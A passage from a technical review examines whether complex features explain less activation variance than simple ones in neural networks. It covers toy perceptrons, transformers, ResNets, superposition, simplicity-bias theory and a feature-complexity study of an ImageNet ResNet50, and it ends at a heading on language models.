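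Architecture may also affect which complex features a model learns. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained MLPs and transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on odd-or-even features of varying length. When a dataset had several features, they all helped predict the same label. The transformers handled noisy features better than the MLPs did, but had difficulty learning complex features, even highly predictive ones with plenty of training data. The MLPs improved steadily on complex features as the data grew.

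The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because at the same width setting the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP, and the two used different learning rates and regularisation. Still, Paren is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from MLPs, because if a transformer never learns a complex feature, the feature isn't there for a plot to hide.

### More features than units

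The penultimate layer in the toy experiments has 64 units and at most five features to represent. Larger models may have more features than units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by representing features as directions that are not perpendicular, which is called superposition. This works when features are rarely active, because then few of them interfere with one another at any time. In one set of experiments, the networks stored features from a set of 400 in 30 dimensions.

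PCA on a 30-dimensional layer gives at most 30 components, so 400 features can't have one each. The pattern in Appendix B.12, where each feature adds one component, must eventually break down if features outnumber units. Each component then mixes many features, so easy features become harder to pick out, as do complex ones. Elhage and colleagues note that PCA may not be a principled method under superposition, and that it is very unclear how much of their toy results carries over to real networks.

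In their networks a feature could have its own dimension, share dimensions with others, or go unlearned. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied what determines which features a network fails to learn. They trained small networks on a mixture of 32 tasks, each of which needed several directions in the input. If task $k$ makes up a fraction $\pi_k$ of the data, and its $j$-th direction accounts for an amount $\lambda_{k,j}$ of the variance in that task's answers, the value of storing that direction is

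$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}.$$

The best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ directions with the highest values and drops the rest. When $N is too small to keep every direction, the network tends to drop those from rare tasks, which have a small $\pi_k$, and those from complex tasks, which spread their answers over many directions, so most of their $\lambda_{k,j}$ are small. This rule is very similar to PCA, except that the network itself discards the information, so no later analysis could recover it.

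Huang and colleagues also watched this happen during training. Narrow networks briefly learned a rare task each time it appeared, but updates from common tasks then overwrote it. Wider networks had enough capacity to fit the common tasks well. Those tasks then produced only weak updates, so the networks could gradually learn the rare task. The researchers found a similar pattern in language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters when they inserted new tasks into the training text at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the low-frequency tasks. They varied the frequency of these tasks but not their complexity, because they considered the complexity of natural tasks difficult to define.

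A complex feature can therefore be missing from a plot either because simpler features hide it or because the network never learned it. Distinguishing these cases requires a test with labels, such as a decoder trained to recover the feature. If larger models learn more of the rare and complex tasks, as these results suggest, they also have a larger number of complex features that could be hidden in a plot. The conjecture would then fit large models better than small ones, where many of those features may not exist.

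### The limits the researchers state

Lampinen and colleagues mention several of these gaps. Their datasets were simple and synthetic, and they say the biases might differ on realistic data with larger sets of entangled features. They studied classification rather than continuous outputs. They also note that their linear regressions could miss a hard feature stored in superposition with noise inputs.

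Their networks were also small. Widening the layers had little effect on the gap between easy and hard features, while adding layers tended to increase it. Even the narrower networks had few features to store, so the width result is weak evidence about what happens when space is short. The depth result suggests that the gap might be larger in deep models, but some training settings shrank or reversed it.

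Because the features affected one another in complicated ways, the researchers wrote that in a system with a rich mixture of tasks it would be "exceedingly difficult to know what kind of biases to expect". This warning applies to their own conjecture, because the experiment in Appendix B.12 varied only the number of easy features and kept the hard feature the same. In a realistic model, the features would differ in rarity, correlation and use all at once.

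## Small transformers and image networks where the pattern shifts or reverses

The extrapolation to larger models assumes that easy features explain more of the variance in a network's activity than hard ones. That was nearly always true of the multilayer perceptrons described so far, but few large models are plain perceptrons. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues also trained small transformers and image networks, again giving every feature its own output. Some features still explained far more variance than others, but the easiest feature did not always explain the most.

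### Letters, brackets and sentences

Each transformer had a four-layer encoder and a four-layer decoder. The encoder reads the whole input and produces one vector per token (a letter, bracket or word). The decoder then reports the features one at a time. The researchers measured variance explained in the encoder's last layer, after joining all the token vectors into one. They also measured it in the decoder's last layer before the output, at the step where the model reports that feature.

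In the letter task, the input was a string of 40 letters, and each of eight features depended on a different part of it. Four features were exact matches, such as whether three particular letters were A, B and C. Three were 1 when all but one of the letters matched a target, and the last was 1 when an odd number of four letters matched. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on 128 such datasets with the outputs in random order, so they could separate the effect of a feature's complexity from the effect of its position in the output.

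The bracket task used strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The model predicted the type of the first bracket, the type of the first bracket at the deepest level, the greatest depth, the number of outermost pairs, and the largest number of pairs directly inside any single pair.

For the third task, a small grammar generated English sentences with either nested or successive clauses. For each sentence, the model predicted the clause structure, the tense, the tone (positive, neutral or negative), which nouns filled particular roles, and whether those nouns were singular or plural.

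| Task | Most variance in the encoder | Most variance in the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | All features low; higher for those spanning more letters, lower for more complex ones | Simpler features, and features reported earlier |
| Brackets | Greatest nesting depth | Type of the first bracket |
| Sentences | Sentence structure | Identity of the nouns |

The decoder in the letter task comes closest to the perceptron result. In a perceptron, an easy feature can hide a hard one because both share one cloud of points, whereas in the decoder each feature has its own cloud, recorded at the step where the model outputs it. A hard feature that explains little variance in its own cloud would still be difficult to see in a plot, but the experiment doesn't show that easy features hide it.

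In the bracket task, a single token determines the type of the first bracket, while the greatest depth depends on the whole string. Yet depth explained the most variance in the encoder, and the decoder nearly reversed the encoder's ranking of features. The transformers did not learn every feature perfectly, which could have affected the ranking. The researchers found no clear relationship between a feature's accuracy and the variance it explained, but accuracy varied so little between training runs that they might have missed one.

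In the sentence task, the identity of the subject noun explained much more variance than tense, even in the decoder, although it is the harder feature. Every verb in a sentence has the same tense, so the model can get the tense from any of them. To identify the subject, it has to work out the sentence's structure and ignore the other nouns. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the difference in variance to the number of possible answers. There are many possible nouns but only two tenses, and each has its own output.

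A simple calculation shows how the number of values can matter. Suppose a feature has $k$ equally common values, and the network represents each one with activity of length 1 in its own direction, with all the directions at right angles. The feature then accounts for a variance of

$$1 - \frac{1}{k},$$

which is 0.5 for two values and 0.9 for ten. Any two values are equally far apart in both cases, so the ten-valued feature holds more variance without being any easier to read.

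The ten-valued feature would also come later in a PCA plot, because its variance is spread over more directions, as with the 16 bit patterns in the perceptrons. Its variance of 0.9 is split among nine directions, with 0.1 in each, while the two-valued feature's variance of 0.5 lies along a single direction.

### Colour against shape

The image experiments began with pictures of a single object that had one of ten colours, one of ten textures and one of ten shapes. The networks had to classify all three. Colour is the easiest feature because any one pixel of the object is enough to identify it. The networks learned shape most slowly.

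Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Lampinen and colleagues compared a plain convolutional network with a ResNet, which also has residual connections that add a block's input to its output. They measured variance explained at the last pooling layer, which averages each filter's responses over the image, and at the penultimate layer.

Colour dominated the pooling layer in the plain networks, but shape dominated it in the ResNets, even though both kinds of network had learned colour first and shape last. In the ResNets, colour led only briefly during training before shape overtook it. The imbalance was weaker at the penultimate layer in both kinds of network.

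This is the clearest reversal in the 2024 paper. In the perceptrons, the feature a network learned first usually ended up with the most variance, but the ResNets learned colour first and it still didn't end up with the most variance.

The researchers suggest that residual connections may favour features that require combining information over a large area. This would also fit the transformer encoders, which have residual connections and gave the most variance to nesting depth and sentence structure. But perceptrons with residual connections still favoured the easy feature. The two image networks also differed in depth and filter sizes, so comparing them doesn't show whether residual connections caused the difference.

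A second set of images contained three objects. The networks reported the colour, texture and shape of one object, and whether the other two matched in each of those properties. Whether two objects match is a relational feature, much closer to XOR than colour is. Every answer now had only two possible values, to remove the advantage that many-valued features had in the sentence task.

At the pooling layer, basic properties explained more variance than relations in both architectures, as one would expect from the perceptrons. But the ResNets now favoured colour and texture over shape. To find out why, Lampinen and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

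| Images and answers | What ResNets favoured |
|---|---|
| One object, ten possible answers per property | Shape |
| One object, two possible answers per property | Shape, less strongly |
| One object to report and two to ignore, two possible answers per property | Colour and texture |

In the last two rows, the network computes the same features of the same object, but the ranking reverses when the surroundings change. A ranking measured on tidy pictures of single objects may therefore not hold for photographs of cluttered scenes, even with the same architecture and features.

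The advantage of basic properties over relations is the more consistent result, because it appeared in both architectures. But it was very weak by the penultimate layer. In the perceptrons, by contrast, the easy feature explained about ten times as much variance as the hard one at that layer. If the gap in a large image model were as small as in these networks, complexity alone would do little to keep a relational feature from appearing in a plot of the penultimate layer.

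### Training choices and convergence

The perceptron result also depends on the network's starting weights and architecture. Smaller random starting weights and extra layers widened the gap, but extra width did not. Using tanh units instead of rectifiers narrowed the gap slightly.

Changing the optimiser alone, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, made little difference. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. Adam, the basis of the methods commonly used for language models, also adjusts each weight's step size according to its recent history. Both optimisers produced a large gap in favour of the easy feature.

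That changed when the researchers added dropout, which randomly switches off units at each training step so that the network can't depend too much on any of them. With SGD, the easy feature still explained more variance, although the gap was smallest at moderate dropout rates. With Adam and most of the other optimisers, moderate or high rates either closed the gap or reversed it, so that the hard feature explained slightly more variance.

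Lampinen and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but their finding that hard features depend on fewer units suggests one possibility. Randomly removing units should disrupt such a feature more, so training may strengthen it or spread it across more units. That could explain some narrowing of the gap, but not why Adam and SGD end up so different.

The reversal appeared only at convergence, when further training no longer changed much. Earlier, when the networks already got 90–95% of the hard answers right on new inputs, the easy feature still dominated under every optimiser. The transformers trained on letters showed no reversal even at convergence. Their ranking stayed fairly consistent across dropout rates, with test accuracy above 99%.

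Lampinen and colleagues therefore expect large models to resemble the earlier stage. Developers typically train these models on complex tasks and stop before full convergence, so the reversal should not occur. This is a conjecture, since the researchers didn't track a large model through training to see whether its ranking changed.

Stopping training early may not guarantee the usual ranking. In the ResNets, shape overtook colour long before training ended. A large model also learns its features at different rates, so when training stops, it may have mastered a common feature long ago and only just begun to learn a rare one.

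The two kinds of training also differ in what the end would look like. In the perceptrons every answer is certain, so the loss keeps falling as the signal for a correct answer grows. The next word in a text is often uncertain. For a two-way choice in which one answer is right a fraction $q$ of the time, the loss is lowest when the signal at the output equals

$$z = \ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

which is about 2.2 for $q = 0.9$. Beyond that point, a stronger signal makes the predictions worse. One cause of the easy feature's long growth in the perceptrons is therefore weaker in language modelling, however long training lasts.

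In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues write that the biases generally persist across optimisers and with dropout. This somewhat overstates the perceptron results with dropout, where the gap had disappeared or reversed at convergence for most optimisers. Unequal shares of variance seem common across architectures, but which features get the larger shares is much less consistent.

### What recent theory explains

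Much of the theory published since 2024 deals with simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first or rely on them most. This theory is relevant to the variance gap, which learning order partly explains.

One account predicts how long a network takes to learn each feature. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, analyse a simplified transformer trained on a regression task. What they call a feature is a direction in the input data, and its strength $\lambda$ is the variance of the inputs along that direction. Under gradient descent, the network learns one direction at a time, strongest first. Early on, the weight $v$ for the direction it is learning grows according to

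$$\tau \frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2,$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets the time scale. Starting from a small weight $v_0$, learning the direction takes a time of roughly $\tau / (\lambda^2 v_0)$. A direction half as strong takes four times as long. Halving the initial weight doubles both learning times, and so doubles the stronger direction's head start.

This suggests that smaller initial weights widened the gap in the perceptrons by giving the easy feature a longer head start. But the theory covers strength rather than complexity. All its directions are equally simple to compute, so it has no counterpart to the odd-or-even feature, which is hard to compute.

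Other optimisers can reduce the differences in learning time between features. Gangavarapu and colleagues show this for sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each update from weights moved slightly in the direction that raises the loss. They then imitated the effect by repeating or augmenting the examples that a small model was slow to learn. This raised the accuracy of several language models on mathematical problems by up to 18% in relative terms. We can't tell from accuracy, however, whether the late-learned features also came to explain more variance.

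The optimiser Muon removes most of the differences in strength between the directions of an update before applying it. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that, in simple matrix problems, Muon learns all directions in parallel when each update uses the full dataset, but that the noise from small batches restores the usual order, with the strongest directions learned first. If the same holds in large models, predicting the learning order would require knowing the batch size as well as the optimiser.

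Other studies test whether a network learns the complex feature at all when a simpler one also predicts the answer. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks to separate a class made up of two clusters of points from a class with one cluster. Networks trained with gradient descent used only one of the two informative coordinates and learned a straight boundary. Those trained with Adam used both and learned a bent boundary closer to the best possible one. The researchers proved this difference for a simplified version of Adam.

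This does not necessarily conflict with the similar gaps Lampinen and colleagues found under SGD and Adam without dropout. Their networks had a separate output for each feature, so they had to learn every feature to succeed, whichever optimiser was used. When features share an output, Adam may produce more networks that contain a complex feature that a plot could miss.

The amount of training data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule $p$ costs $L(p)$ bits to write down, plus an average of $D(p)$ extra bits per example for its imperfect predictions. With $N$ examples, the total is $L(p) + N\,D(p)$. A complex but more accurate rule becomes cheaper than a simple one when

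$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}.$$

If the complex rule takes 10,000 more bits to write down and saves a tenth of a bit per example, the switch to it comes at 100,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where colour was a simple clue to the label and the digit's shape was a more complex one. As the training set grew, the networks switched between features in the order the theory predicted.

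When Paren trained transformers on odd-or-even features for a fixed number of steps, using more distinct examples could slow learning so much that final accuracy fell. In one comparison, the transformers did worse with twice the width setting, 30 times as many examples and twice as many steps. More data did let them learn harder features when the number of steps grew in proportion to the data. To tell whether a model has learned a complex feature, one therefore needs to know how long it trained, as well as its size and dataset.

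There is better evidence that the order of learning extends to larger models. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of training dynamics, describes language models whose predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. This holds across model sizes and architectures, but it is a pattern in the models' predictions, so we can't tell from it how much of their activity each kind of statistic takes up.

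Biderman and colleagues also note that researchers define "simple" differently. Some study how quickly a function varies with its input, and others study whether a pattern depends on averages, pairs or larger groups of variables. These definitions are related, but neither is a special case of the other. The review raises the possibility that networks favour common patterns rather than simple ones, and that the common patterns in natural data happen to be simple. If so, complexity itself would matter less than the perceptron experiments suggest, although those experiments found a large gap between features that were equally common.

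One recent result on natural images supports a separate role for complexity. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) describes networks that learned whether a group of pictures contained an odd or even number of animals. When the task required combining more pictures, their representations took a less direct path through training, with a measure of indirectness rising from 1.54 to 4.41 and then 8.13 at roughly matched accuracy. Complexity therefore affects learning on natural images as well as on strings of bits, but a less direct path during training doesn't imply a small share of the variance at the end.

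### What a forecast would have to specify

The prediction that complex features will explain less variance than simple ones is too vague to test on a larger model. In the transformer trained on the bracket task, it would have held for the decoder but not the encoder. In the ResNets, it would have failed on images of a single object but held when the images also contained two irrelevant objects.

To make a usable forecast, a researcher would name two features and explain in what sense one is more complex. They would give each feature's frequency, its number of possible values and what the model uses it for. They would also specify the architecture, layer, kind of inputs, stage of training, optimiser and any dropout, and whether the forecast is about total variance explained or rank among the principal components.

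For example, one could predict that in the last layer of a particular language model, whether the subject is plural explains less variance than whether the verb is in the past tense. In the test sentences, each feature would be true half the time and independent of the other. To confirm that the model had learned both features, one would first check that a decoder could recover them. The prediction could easily be wrong, and even if it were right, it would provide little evidence about other pairs of features.

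The evidence better supports a weaker forecast, that some features a large model uses will explain far less variance than others. Lampinen and colleagues found that features explained unequal shares of variance in perceptrons, transformers and both kinds of image network, even where the ranking was unexpected. That is enough to expect plots to miss features that matter. Researchers would have to measure the large model itself to learn whether the missing features are mostly the complex ones.

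## Ten thousand features in an ImageNet classifier

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) came fairly close to making that measurement in an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs. They extracted 10,000 directions from the network's activity, estimated how much computation each one takes, and compared this with how much it contributes to the network's decisions. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) cite the study as showing "broadly compatible patterns" in a more realistic setting, with less control over the task. The study isn't an entirely independent check, because Lampinen and Hermann also co-wrote it.

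### From photographs to directions

The network is a ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers and residual connections. Fel and colleagues trained it for 90 epochs, or passes, through ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs, which show 1,000 classes of animals and objects. It labelled 78.9% of the validation images correctly, about as well as other published ResNet50s.

Unlike the toy networks, an ImageNet classifier comes with no list of its features, so Fel and colleagues had to look for candidates in the activations. They used the penultimate layer, which has 2,048 units at each of 49 positions in the image, and treated every position in every photograph as a separate sample, some 58 million in all. Then they applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which, like a sparse autoencoder, rebuilds each activation vector $h$ by adding up directions from a dictionary:

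$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} z_i\, d_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0.$$

The method chooses the directions $d_i$ and the amounts $z_i$ to minimize the squared error. The dictionary has room for ten directions per class, or almost five times as many directions as units in total. When the rebuilt activations replaced the originals, the network made the same prediction more than 99% of the time.

Fel and colleagues use "feature" to mean $z_i$, which measures how strongly an image activates one of these directions. A name such as "whiskers" is a person's description of the images that activate a direction, and nobody checked it against a definition of whiskers.

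### The complexity score

The complexity score measures how deep into the network one has to go before a simple decoder can recover a direction's value $z$. Fel and colleagues calculate it in three steps:

1. At each layer $\ell$, they fit a linear probe, which predicts $z$ from a weighted sum of that layer's activations.
2. They take the share of the variation in $z$ that the probe recovers, $R^2_\ell$, and multiply it by the variance of $z$.
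3. They average the results over all $n$ layers and subtract the average from one.

$$K(z) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}(z)\, R^2_\ell$$

This $R^2$ is a decoder's, not the variance explained used for the toy networks. Suppose that a network has four layers and that two directions each have a variance of 1:

| Direction | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Average | Complexity |
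|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green area | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Whiskers | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

A probe can decode both directions perfectly from the last layer. The whiskers direction gets the higher score because a probe can hardly decode it from earlier layers.

The score therefore runs from 0 (simple) to 1 (complex). One sentence in the paper seems to reverse this by describing a direction with a higher score as readily accessible. That description is true of the average in step 3 but not of the final score, and the paper's appendix follows the formula.

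The score would also rank the toy features as expected. Lampinen and colleagues could decode the copied bit with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. A probe could recover the odd-or-even answer only after several layers of computation.

The score can overestimate complexity because a linear probe misses information that a layer holds in some other form. Fel and colleagues also assume that each layer makes every feature as easy to read linearly as it can, which they acknowledge is clearly false early in training.

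The other problem is the variance in step 2. If a direction has a variance of only 0.2, its score is 0.8 even when a probe can read it perfectly at every layer. Fel and colleagues expect variances of around 1 because the network's inputs and layers are normalised, and they found scores between 0 and 1. But normalising a layer doesn't give every direction in it the same variance. Where the variances differ, weakly represented directions will look more complex than they are. Under the extrapolation, complex features are weakly represented, so a score that partly measures how weakly a feature is represented can't provide a clean test of it.

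### The importance score

Before the network produces probabilities, it computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the activations in the penultimate layer. Those activations are roughly a sum of dictionary directions, so the class score splits into one contribution per direction:

$$y \approx \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $w_i$ combines the direction $d_i$ with the output weights for that class. The importance of a direction is the average size of its contribution,

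$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\,\lvert w_i z_i\rvert.$$

Because of the absolute value, evidence against a class counts as much as evidence for it. Most of the directions that count against a class were simple. The calculation is this easy only in the penultimate layer, because nonlinear steps separate the directions in any earlier layer from the class scores.

### What simple and complex directions look like

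Fel and colleagues calculated the complexity scores on 20,000 validation images. Ten thousand directions are too many to inspect, so they grouped similar ones into 150 clusters and examined 30 that covered the whole range of complexity.

| Complexity | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Sky, sea, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds, watermarks |
| Medium | Low-resolution images, people, trademarks |
| High | Ears, curves, insect legs, whiskers |

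Insect legs and whiskers had the highest scores. Both are thread-like structures, which image networks are known to have difficulty tracing. The network also has directions for people, although ImageNet has no class for them, which shows that a network can represent properties nobody trained it to report.

Later studies found a similar progression in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch as a token. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes 6,600 hand-labelled directions from all layers of three such models. Colours and lines were common in early layers and objects in later ones. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) used software to score the visual complexity of the images that most activated each unit. The scores rose steadily with depth in every model except DINOv2, which was trained without labels. Its scores peaked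 in the middle layers.

However, these studies measure different things, and a photograph can look intricate yet take little computation to recognise. They also disagree about particular cases. The 2025 study of hand-labelled directions found curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer, whereas curves are among the complex directions in the ResNet50. The direction associated with curves in a ResNet's penultimate layer may represent something more elaborate than an early curve detector does.

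### How the network builds them

Simple and complex directions also reach the penultimate layer by different routes. Fel and colleagues compared the 100 simplest directions with the 100 most complex, looking separately at the activity that residual connections carry forward and at what each block adds to it. For the simplest, the activity carried forward already held nearly all the information after about the third block, and later blocks changed it little. For the most complex, the information built up gradually in both the carried activity and the blocks' additions. They found the same trend in another ResNet50 with a new dictionary and a different measure of information. Fel and colleagues call the result expected, and it partly follows from how they chose the directions, because a direction that a probe can read early must be in the early activity.

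Complex directions also tended to emerge later in training. The researchers tested how well a probe could recover the values of the final epoch's directions from the penultimate layer at each earlier epoch. The correlation between complexity and late emergence was close to 0.5. This agrees with the toy experiments, in which networks learned hard features last, but it means that complexity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in timing. Even that may be too high, because the variance of $z$ enters both scores, so a direction with a small variance would seem both more complex and later to emerge.

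### Complexity and importance

After the first epoch, Fel and colleagues saw no relationship between a direction's complexity and its importance. By epoch 90, more complex directions clearly tended to contribute less to the class scores.

Some of this trend could be an artefact. Both scores depend on the size of $z$, so a direction with small values could seem both complex and unimportant. But the researchers scored the directions the same way after the first epoch, so the same artefact should have appeared then. Unless the directions' variances became much more unequal during training, something else must also have changed.

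The trend also has exceptions. In another appendix, Fel and colleagues describe animal directions as more complex than most, probably because telling similar species apart requires fine detail, but also as among the more predictive. They mention grass and waves as examples of simple directions that play a supporting role. So one large and recognisable group of complex directions seems to matter a good deal to the network's decisions.

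Fel and colleagues also extracted a new dictionary at every epoch of training. The average complexity of its directions rose quickly and then levelled off, but the complexity of the most important 1% fell, which is the study's most surprising finding. They compare this to sedimentation, with the important features settling into earlier and earlier layers. If that is right, a complex feature that matters a lot may not stay complex, which would leave fewer important complex features that a plot could fail to show.

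That interpretation has some problems. Because each epoch has its own dictionary, the most important 1% of directions may differ between epochs. Their average complexity could fall because simple directions replaced complex ones in that group. The probe's main assumption also fails early in training, which may have inflated the early scores. Fel and colleagues add that the most important directions may simply be the ones that occur most often.

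Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, deal with the first problem by following individual directions. They trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs and fitted sparse autoencoders to many combinations of epoch and layer. They matched directions by checking whether the same images activated them. Directions moved towards earlier layers more often than towards deeper ones, mostly in the first part of training. Where movement was strongest, the average shift was about two and a half layers. From any starting point, at most 4% of directions moved deeper.

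Järve and colleagues describe this as consistent with the ResNet50 study. It makes a real shift towards earlier layers more plausible, but they didn't measure importance, so we don't know whether the most important directions moved the furthest. They also found that directions became more specialised. Of the active directions they classified, 8% responded mainly to a single class at epoch 1 and 33% at epoch 300.

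### What complex directions contribute

Fel and colleagues removed directions step by step, beginning with the most complex, and accuracy fell noticeably. They call the complex directions "support features" because few of them matter much alone, but together they do. Removing many directions of any kind would probably do some damage, so the result doesn't show that complex directions matter more than an equal number of simple ones.

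The researchers compare this with earlier work on pruning, which found that removing apparently unimportant parts of a network mainly hurt its performance on rare items. A complex direction might likewise be decisive for a few photographs and irrelevant to the rest. This rarity would make its average contribution small and reduce its variance.

Two other results resemble the toy experiments. When Fel and colleagues added random noise to the pixels, the values of complex directions varied more than those of simple ones. In the toy network, a smaller disturbance flipped the hard feature's answers, although the researchers applied it to the activations rather than the input. Complex directions were also less redundant, meaning that masking some of the units removed more of the information about them. That fits the finding that hard features depend on fewer units. But a direct measure of how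 many units each direction involves showed no clear relationship with complexity, so the evidence is mixed.

### Importance is not variance

The extrapolation is about how much of a network's activity each feature accounts for, but Fel and colleagues measured how much each direction contributes to decisions. In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues cite this ResNet50 study as evidence of "similar biases in larger models trained on more naturalistic data". But the biases they had just described were differences in variance explained, which the study doesn't report.

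An illustration shows how far the two can come apart. Take five directions of equal length, each of which is either on or off in any given image:

| Direction | Value when on | Images where it is on | Output weight | Importance | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and common | 4 | 50% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Weakly represented | 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rare | 4 | 12.5% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Little used | 4 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 |
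| Weak with a large weight | 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 0.25 |

The weak, rare and little-used directions all have an importance of 0.5. The little-used direction has the same variance as the strong one, so it would be just as prominent in a plot. The weak direction with a large weight is as important as the strong one but has a sixteenth of the variance. This last case is the concern in the extrapolation, and it resembles the hard feature in the toy network, where a small amount of activity controlled an output.

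We therefore can't infer from the low importance of complex directions how visible they would be. They may be weakly represented, rare, or strongly represented but little used. To settle this, one could regress the penultimate layer's activations on each direction's value, as Lampinen and colleagues did for the toy features, and compare the variance each direction explains with a version of the complexity score that gives every direction a variance of 1.

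### Competition for the same labels

Each toy feature had its own output, but in the ImageNet classifier every direction contributes to the same 1,000 class scores. Features in photographs also tend to occur together, as fish and water do. A complex direction may therefore have low importance only because a simpler property already predicts the class, as in Hermann and Lampinen's single-output networks. Lampinen and colleagues note that most earlier research on simplicity bias has the same limitation, because it studied features that all helped predict a single label.

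The effect of competition can be extreme. In 2020, Shah and colleagues built a dataset of images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but every network they trained used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change the answer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this task with a spectral analysis that treats the top ranks as the most important features. On that basis, it concludes that networks generally do attend to the photograph. A feature can therefore seem absent from a network's behaviour and still appear in an analysis of its internals, which is the opposite of what the extrapolation predicts. However, the task has only two classes and is very different from sorting ordinary photographs into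 a thousand.

Competition between features also depends on the amount of data. Marty and colleagues predict when a network will switch from a simple feature to a complex one, and they point out that near the switch it may use both but only partly exploit the complex one. The "support features" in the ResNet50 could be an example, but nobody has tested this on ImageNet.

To find out what a network needs, one can remove information from the images and see how much accuracy falls. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, did this with photographs from 16 broad categories:

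| What the researchers removed | Accuracy kept by a standard ResNet50 |
|---|---|
| Texture, by smoothing the image | 80% |
| Overall shape, by shuffling large pieces | 83% |
| Local shape, by shuffling smaller pieces | 28% |

People kept 76% of their accuracy without local shape. A ResNet50 trained with newer methods kept 62%, so the dependence on local shape comes largely from training rather than architecture.

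These results complicate the idea that simple features dominate a classifier's decisions. The network did quite well without texture, which is often given as an example of a simple feature that networks favour. Ears and insect legs are local shapes, and both are among the complex directions in the ResNet50. The network may therefore depend heavily on complex properties as a group, even if each direction has a small importance score. The match between local shape and complexity is only approximate, because local shape also includes simple lines, and shuffling small pieces creates many false edges. Burgert and colleagues didn't score any of these properties for complexity.

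A newer model provides a clearer exception. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extracted 32,000 directions from DINOv2 and measured their importance for several tasks. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, the three most important directions regularly included one that was active everywhere in the image except on the animal. Removing the animal made this activity disappear. The direction represents something like "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here", which can't be determined from a single patch of background. The paper doesn't give it a complexity score, but it looks more like the relational features in the toy experiments than like a colour.

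The same study suggests that a direction's importance depends on the task. Classifying images used a broad range of directions, while estimating depth and outlining objects used smaller sets, often with little overlap. A direction that contributes almost nothing to ImageNet classification could be essential for estimating depth, so low importance for one task is a poor reason to ignore a direction in a model used for many.

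### Finding complex directions, and missing them

The ResNet50 study also provides some evidence against the more pessimistic readings of the extrapolation. Its unsupervised method found directions for whiskers and insect legs in a layer that represents thousands of things, although nobody had specified either feature in advance. Fel and colleagues then synthesised images for these directions, and people could recognise what the images showed. Unsupervised methods can therefore find at least some complex features.

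Fel and colleagues made a UMAP plot in which the more complex directions occupied regions of their own. Each point in that plot was a direction, whereas the extrapolation is about plots of inputs, so the result doesn't contradict the claim about typical plots. A plot of directions gives every direction one point, however weak, so low variance can't hide a direction. Whether whiskers would form a visible group in a plot of photographs remains untested.

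People can also overlook a direction after it has been found. In the 2025 study of hand-labelled directions, people rated how interpretable the directions were without knowing which came from sparse autoencoders and which were single units. Ratings were lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Many middle-layer directions stood for abstract properties, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene, and people needed considerable effort to recognise them. Someone skimming thousands of images would probably miss such directions, however much variance they had.

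Finally, the dictionary itself may be incomplete. In non-negative matrix factorisation, as in a sparse autoencoder, giving a direction to a feature with very low variance does little to reduce the reconstruction error. In DINOv2, the dictionary had many directions in some parts of the activation space and few in others. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the method assigned more directions to the parts with more variance.

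The ResNet50's top predictions from the original and rebuilt activations agree 99% of the time, which limits how much the dictionary can have missed that affects those predictions. But the remaining 1% would be 500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The dictionary could have missed a complex, weak feature that is decisive only for unusual images among those 500. That feature would also be missing from the complexity scores, the importance scores and the list of support features, because all three are based on the dictionary.

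## Language models in which one direction holds most of the variance

Several groups have measured how much variance each direction explains in language models, though nobody has reported this for the ImageNet classifier. In the middle layers of many language models, a single direction explains most of the variance, and that direction has very little to do with the meaning of the text.

A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Because of its residual connections, a value that one layer adds to a token's vector stays there until a later layer cancels it. A cloud of points from a language model usually has one point per token.

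### A few enormous values

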